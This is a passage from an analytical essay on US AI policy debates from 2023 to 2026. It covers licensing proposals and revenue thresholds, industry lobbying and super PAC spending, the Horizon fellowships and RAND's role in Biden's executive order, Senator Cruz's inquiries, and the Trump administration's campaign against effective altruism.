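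The companies' positions fit the capture argument less well. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, as the argument predicts. But in June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had a financial stake in Anthropic, while Open Philanthropy's money for OpenAI was a grant. If the network had been pushing licences to make its funder richer, one would expect Anthropic to have been keener on them.

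### A start-up and a leading laboratory

Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, disputed that licences and similar rules would help the leading firms. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would create "unique hurdles and costs specifically for companies that already have vast resources". He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems that the rules need not cover. Raji, by contrast, thought that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Who is right depends largely on how advanced a model must be before the rules apply.

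Raji is clearly right about a licence for all advanced AI in the following hypothetical case. A start-up has annual revenue of $10 million, a laboratory has $10 billion, and the testing, security and legal work for either rule costs each of them $5 million a year. Under the licence, the start-up pays half its revenue and the laboratory pays 0.05%. If the licence takes six months to arrive and the start-up has a year's cash left, the start-up spends half of that cash before it can release anything, while the laboratory can go on selling its older models.

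If the duty instead begins at $500 million in annual revenue, as in New York's RAISE Act, only the laboratory pays, and the start-up owes nothing until its revenue has grown fiftyfold. Levine is right in this case, although $5 million would hardly slow a company of the laboratory's size.

Most start-ups would never need the licence for advanced general-purpose models, as Levine could point out, because they build small models or products that run on someone else's. But a start-up that threatens OpenAI's position is likely to be training a model as good as OpenAI's, and it would need the licence. As published, the Blumenthal-Hawley plan set no minimum company size. A licence fixed at the level of GPT-4 would by now cover models from many smaller developers, and the facial-recognition clause could have covered small companies from the start. That clause addressed a present harm, so critics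 of existential-risk policy can't assume that rules on present harms would burden small firms less.

A revenue threshold exempts a company with billions from investors and no sales, however dangerous its model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, tried to address this gap with several tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. In an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters said tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller innovators red tape.

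### The industry's campaign against frontier rules

Congress never passed the Blumenthal-Hawley plan. By spring 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign against strict safety rules, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch on the same side. They told lawmakers that AI was a business opportunity and that tight regulation would hand the lead to China. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said he would need to know exactly what threat a law was meant to stop. Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of talks with IBM and its allies.

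This counts against the displacement argument. If fear of catastrophe had been crowding out work on bias and privacy, that work should have gained support once the fear subsided. Instead, support grew for leaving the industry alone. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The 2024 campaign is easier to reconcile with the capture argument. Meta and IBM were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and companies in that position would oppose a licence if they expected it to protect the leader.

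States moved first to regulate frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws are much closer to the second rule in the example than to a general licence.

OpenAI's president and its investors then helped fund a fight against such laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 and wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war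 could reshape Congress* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself.

Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to a count that Stan cites, AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races over the cycle. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost.

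OpenAI's president and investors would have had little reason to spend so much against Bores if they expected laws like his to protect the company. Their spending weakens the claim that leading AI firms want frontier regulation to protect them from competition, at least when the regulation exempts small competitors. Anthropic is a harder case because it has close ties to Open Philanthropy's leaders and wants more regulation, and a company can gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. But the state laws place most of their requirements on the largest developers, so start-ups are unlikely to be the ones that lose out.

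OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress on AI and other issues in 2025, far more than Horizon's recorded grants for the three years to 2024. Raji's civil-society allies are probably still outspent, but companies now account for much of the gap.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government adopted something close to licensing by other means. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws for hackers to use it as a weapon. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's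 request, and released it generally only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

The Center is a progressive advocacy group that criticises the president, and "licensing" is the Center's term. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two leading companies did hold back products when the government wanted them to, and OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

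Levine had predicted that frontier rules would burden the biggest firms, and in June they did. The long-run effect on competition is much less certain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that in October the government had still not published its framework, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, warned that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. That would favour the company with the best relations with the White House, which is a different kind of capture from the one Raji described.

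By December, Congress had returned to the idea of licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Two competing House proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. Lieu had changed his mind again by July, when he introduced a bill requiring the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems. Raji's central prediction that small firms couldn't cope with a licensing law remains untested, because none has taken effect yet.

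Schiff has also sponsored bills on present harms. He and the Republican John Curtis introduced one in February 2026 to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, and another to protect children from chatbots. One senator can evidently work on both kinds of risk, but getting either kind of bill passed is harder. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Venkatasubramanian was right that Congress has little time for technology, but this also held up work on catastrophic risk. One of the stalled bills would have required incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

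## How the article changed the argument over effective altruism

Bordelon's article affected how people argued about effective altruism, as other reporters and then a senator repeated its claims, often altering them. It does not seem to have changed any rule on congressional fellowships.

In the Fortune newsletter four days later, Lazzaro treated the fellowships as a new kind of technology lobbying, in which "Silicon Valley forces" were trying to sway officials from the inside. The newsletter also cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent lobbying the federal government in 2022, although Bordelon had not reported that any of them paid for Horizon's fellows. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, said a "left-wing" organization was funding the network, a label Bordelon never used. His article evidently appealed both to people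 who distrusted technology companies and to people who distrusted liberal donors.

A week after the article, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several more groups had just started, most of them with links to effective altruism. Matsakis mentioned Politico's work only as further reading, so this was largely separate evidence that the network was growing. Open Philanthropy did not fund all of these groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy, but the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was funding it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance.

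Effective altruists who discussed the article online disagreed about it. Some thought Bordelon had asked for less evidence from the movement's critics than from its defenders. One person found the conflict-of-interest charge reasonable, given the foundation's ties to AI companies, but guessed that Horizon would look no worse than most corporate and foundation lobbying. Another blamed the movement for writing about AI mainly for insiders. The complaint about evidence has some merit. When Levine argued that rules on advanced models would help start-ups, Bordelon answered that many experts disagreed and quoted one who simply asserted the opposite. But he gave Horizon and the foundation plenty of space to reply.

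### RAND and Biden's executive order

Bordelon followed up in December 2023, reporting that RAND had played a key part in drafting the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report their work and safety tests to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters.

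This was better evidence of influence than anything in the October article, because it concerned the text of an actual policy. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", the Washington Examiner later reported. A researcher told Bordelon that RAND, by being the first to recommend key provisions, had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a conservative site. Hiday, RAND's spokesman, replied that RAND existed to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

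Hiday's answer is reasonable, since governments often ask think tanks for drafts, but it doesn't show whether RAND would have recommended the same rules without Open Philanthropy's money. We also learn little about Horizon from the report, because its two central figures, Matheny and Alstott, worked for RAND.

On 14 December, just before that report appeared, six leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. NIST had told committee staff in November that it planned to give research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition, but then did not mention the grants at a public meeting or a later briefing. The lawmakers also complained that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

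The lawmakers did not name the groups, but they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Two anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a major technology company, said that RAND was one of the groups, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. NIST said it was looking at ways to hold a competition and had not made any decisions.

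The letter came two months after Bordelon's first article, but nothing shows that the article prompted it. Its complaints were about grant procedure and scientific standards, which are the committee's ordinary business. The letter also weakens the idea that the network had taken over Washington, because the committee's leaders publicly criticised AI safety research even though the committee had a Horizon fellow working on AI that autumn.

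VentureBeat acknowledged that Bordelon's reporting had prompted its own coverage of effective altruism. In January 2024, the site asked people outside the movement whether they agreed with an anonymous biosecurity researcher, quoted by Bordelon, who had described the movement's funders as "an epic infiltration" of policy circles. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, disagreed. He said officials there had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived, and anyone who thought they were "being duped" was wrong. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, thought the movement's philosophy unhelpful but invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, "because it is not set up to do that".

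Both men were defending institutions they had worked for. Beall's objection is still useful, because the word "infiltration" implies that officials had no worries about AI until someone introduced them. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, rejected the view that business motives alone explained the push to keep advanced models secure, but he shared the critics' fear that existential risk would displace other concerns. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance".

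### Senator Cruz's inquiry

The clearest documented effect of the October article came in July 2024. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Federal Trade Commission and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation about staff lent to them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In his NSF letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their funders' benefit, and he cited only Bordelon's article for this claim.

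The White House had said in April that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest, though he recognised that agencies could also have given the work to existing employees. His questions to NSF would have helped settle the matter. He asked it to list everyone working there under the Act or similar programs, with their duties and written agreements. He also asked how many people it had hired for AI work since October 2023, and how many existing employees had taken on AI duties or moved to them full time.

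These were sensible questions. The Government Accountability Office had found in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used the Act, as Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* noted. But Cruz left Congress out of his inquiry, even though Bordelon's main findings were about congressional offices, including those of two Republican senators. The Commerce Committee had itself hired a former Horizon fellow.

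Cruz wanted answers by 15 July. NSF had not responded when his staff contacted it earlier, and no reply from any of the four agencies seems to be public. Axios had expected a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but he doesn't seem to have published any findings. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which may have removed much of the reason to continue.

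### How the claim changed

Cruz also changed what Bordelon had reported. His letter to NSF gave Eric Schmidt and Moskovitz as examples of private money in government. He cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. From these examples, Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside to hold back competitors. His Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, suggested that agencies were temporarily hiring "Big Tech AI employees".

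Neither example supports Cruz's claim. Schmidt had left Google, and Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, ran an office software company. Cruz also named two officials who had previously worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he offered no evidence that either company was still paying them. He treated a donor with shares in an AI company as if he were the AI industry itself. Stretton had already done the same in Bordelon's article when he spoke of the industry "inserting its staffers".

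Cruz went further in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 about RAND's part in the executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). After describing RAND's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and cited another of Bordelon's articles, from February 2024. But Open Philanthropy gave away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and neither AI company is known to have funded it.

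Other details in the letter vary in accuracy. Cruz told Matheny that he was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Matheny had joined the trust in September 2023, and RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". But VentureBeat reported in January 2024 that he had left at the end of 2023. Cruz relied on Anthropic's announcement from the previous September, so his statement was probably more than eight months out of date. He also wrote that Matheny was on Horizon's board, which the Washington Examiner later described as an advisory board. His figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 matches the two grants he cited.

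Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order, name the staff who worked on it, and identify anyone at RAND whom another organization had paid since January 2021. RAND doesn't seem to have published an answer.

Cruz objected to the order for a different reason than the critics in Bordelon's article. He thought the Biden administration was using AI safety as an excuse to censor Americans, much as he believed it had used misinformation on social media. He had earlier dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted lawmakers to take such harms seriously. Cruz adopted their suspicion of the funders and their fear that big companies would benefit, but he opposed much of what they wanted the government to do.

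### Two reports in the Washington Examiner

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon again, citing the new evidence about fellows and chip export controls. It reused Stretton's remark about the AI industry without mentioning that he had made it two years earlier. It also reported that both fellows whose profiles mentioned export controls had been offered further work in government. While Senator Banks's office was hosting a fellow, it had joined Elizabeth Warren's office in writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. His chip bill had since become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

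Stretton's earlier remark does not fit this evidence well. Export controls limit what Nvidia can sell, so a fellow who supported them was working against the interests of the industry's main chip supplier. The controls might help Anthropic, which favours them, but the paper had no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or the foundation had asked for the work. Horizon repeated its defence that it took no policy positions.

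The second report, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while a White House official in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, where Matheny had been the founding director. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

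The records confirm that people moved between the network and the White House, and that Matheny recruited from his old institution, but they are much weaker evidence of a paid conflict of interest. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic was new when Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, and it sent its letter to the Trump administration years later. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The paper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

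The Washington Examiner quoted Cruz's statement about "reasonable concerns" to show that others saw a problem. Cruz had taken those concerns from Bordelon, so treating the senator and the October article as separate sources counts the same critics twice. Cruz's office did not respond to the paper's request for comment.

### The Trump administration's attacks

By November 2025 the movement had a more powerful opponent in David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. That month he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups with money from effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations calling for advanced AI to be strictly regulated or halted.

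The attacks spread in September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". Within days, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as "the enemy".

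There is no good evidence that Bordelon's article led to any of this. Scribner connected the attacks to calls for a slowdown and to fear of losing to China, and named Open Philanthropy only in connection with its old grant to OpenAI. Three years of reporting had probably made the movement a more familiar target, but an administration that wanted faster AI development had enough reason to attack people who wanted to slow it down.

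The accusation had also reversed. In 2023 critics said the movement served AI companies by distracting regulators from the harm those companies were already doing, whereas in 2026 officials said it hurt American AI by frightening people into regulating it. This was largely because the debate in Washington had shifted from how to regulate AI to whether to regulate it. When Bordelon wrote, senators from both parties were preparing to regulate AI, so Raji and Venkatasubramanian were arguing over which harms the rules should cover. By 2026 the administration opposed most regulation, although that June it had asked companies to let it examine their most advanced models. Officials who opposed a rule altogether cared much less about whether it would favour OpenAI over a start-up.

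Officials repeated the 2023 article's account of a billionaire paying for a coordinated network, and Venkatasubramanian's view that the network's fears were science fiction. They dropped his argument that bias and other present harms needed attention first. Anthropic's role in the debate also changed. Raji had named it among the firms that licensing would protect. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported a campaign to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Neither he nor his sister Daniela has identified as an effective altruist, though many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement.

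People on the left remained suspicious of Silicon Valley money. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026) that the technology elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, had told VentureBeat much the same in 2024, though he was also talking about the beliefs of people at rival companies.

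Not everyone on the right backed the administration. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had helped start the group and that some Trump allies suspected it was a grassroots front for wealthy donors. Skaggs had raised a similar suspicion about Horizon in 2023, but he was asking for disclosure, and knowing who paid for a campaign doesn't show whether its proposal is good.

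The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch effective altruism, answered the administration in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He wrote that an internal White House memo had accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", and pointed to the $1.4 billion its supporters had directed to charities that he said should save more than 340,000 lives. That is a strong reply to the memo, but it doesn't address the movement's part in AI policy, which had prompted the attacks.

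The campaign had not obviously made people less afraid of AI. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began, but AI leaders had also been issuing warnings that month, and one poll can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of the warnings.
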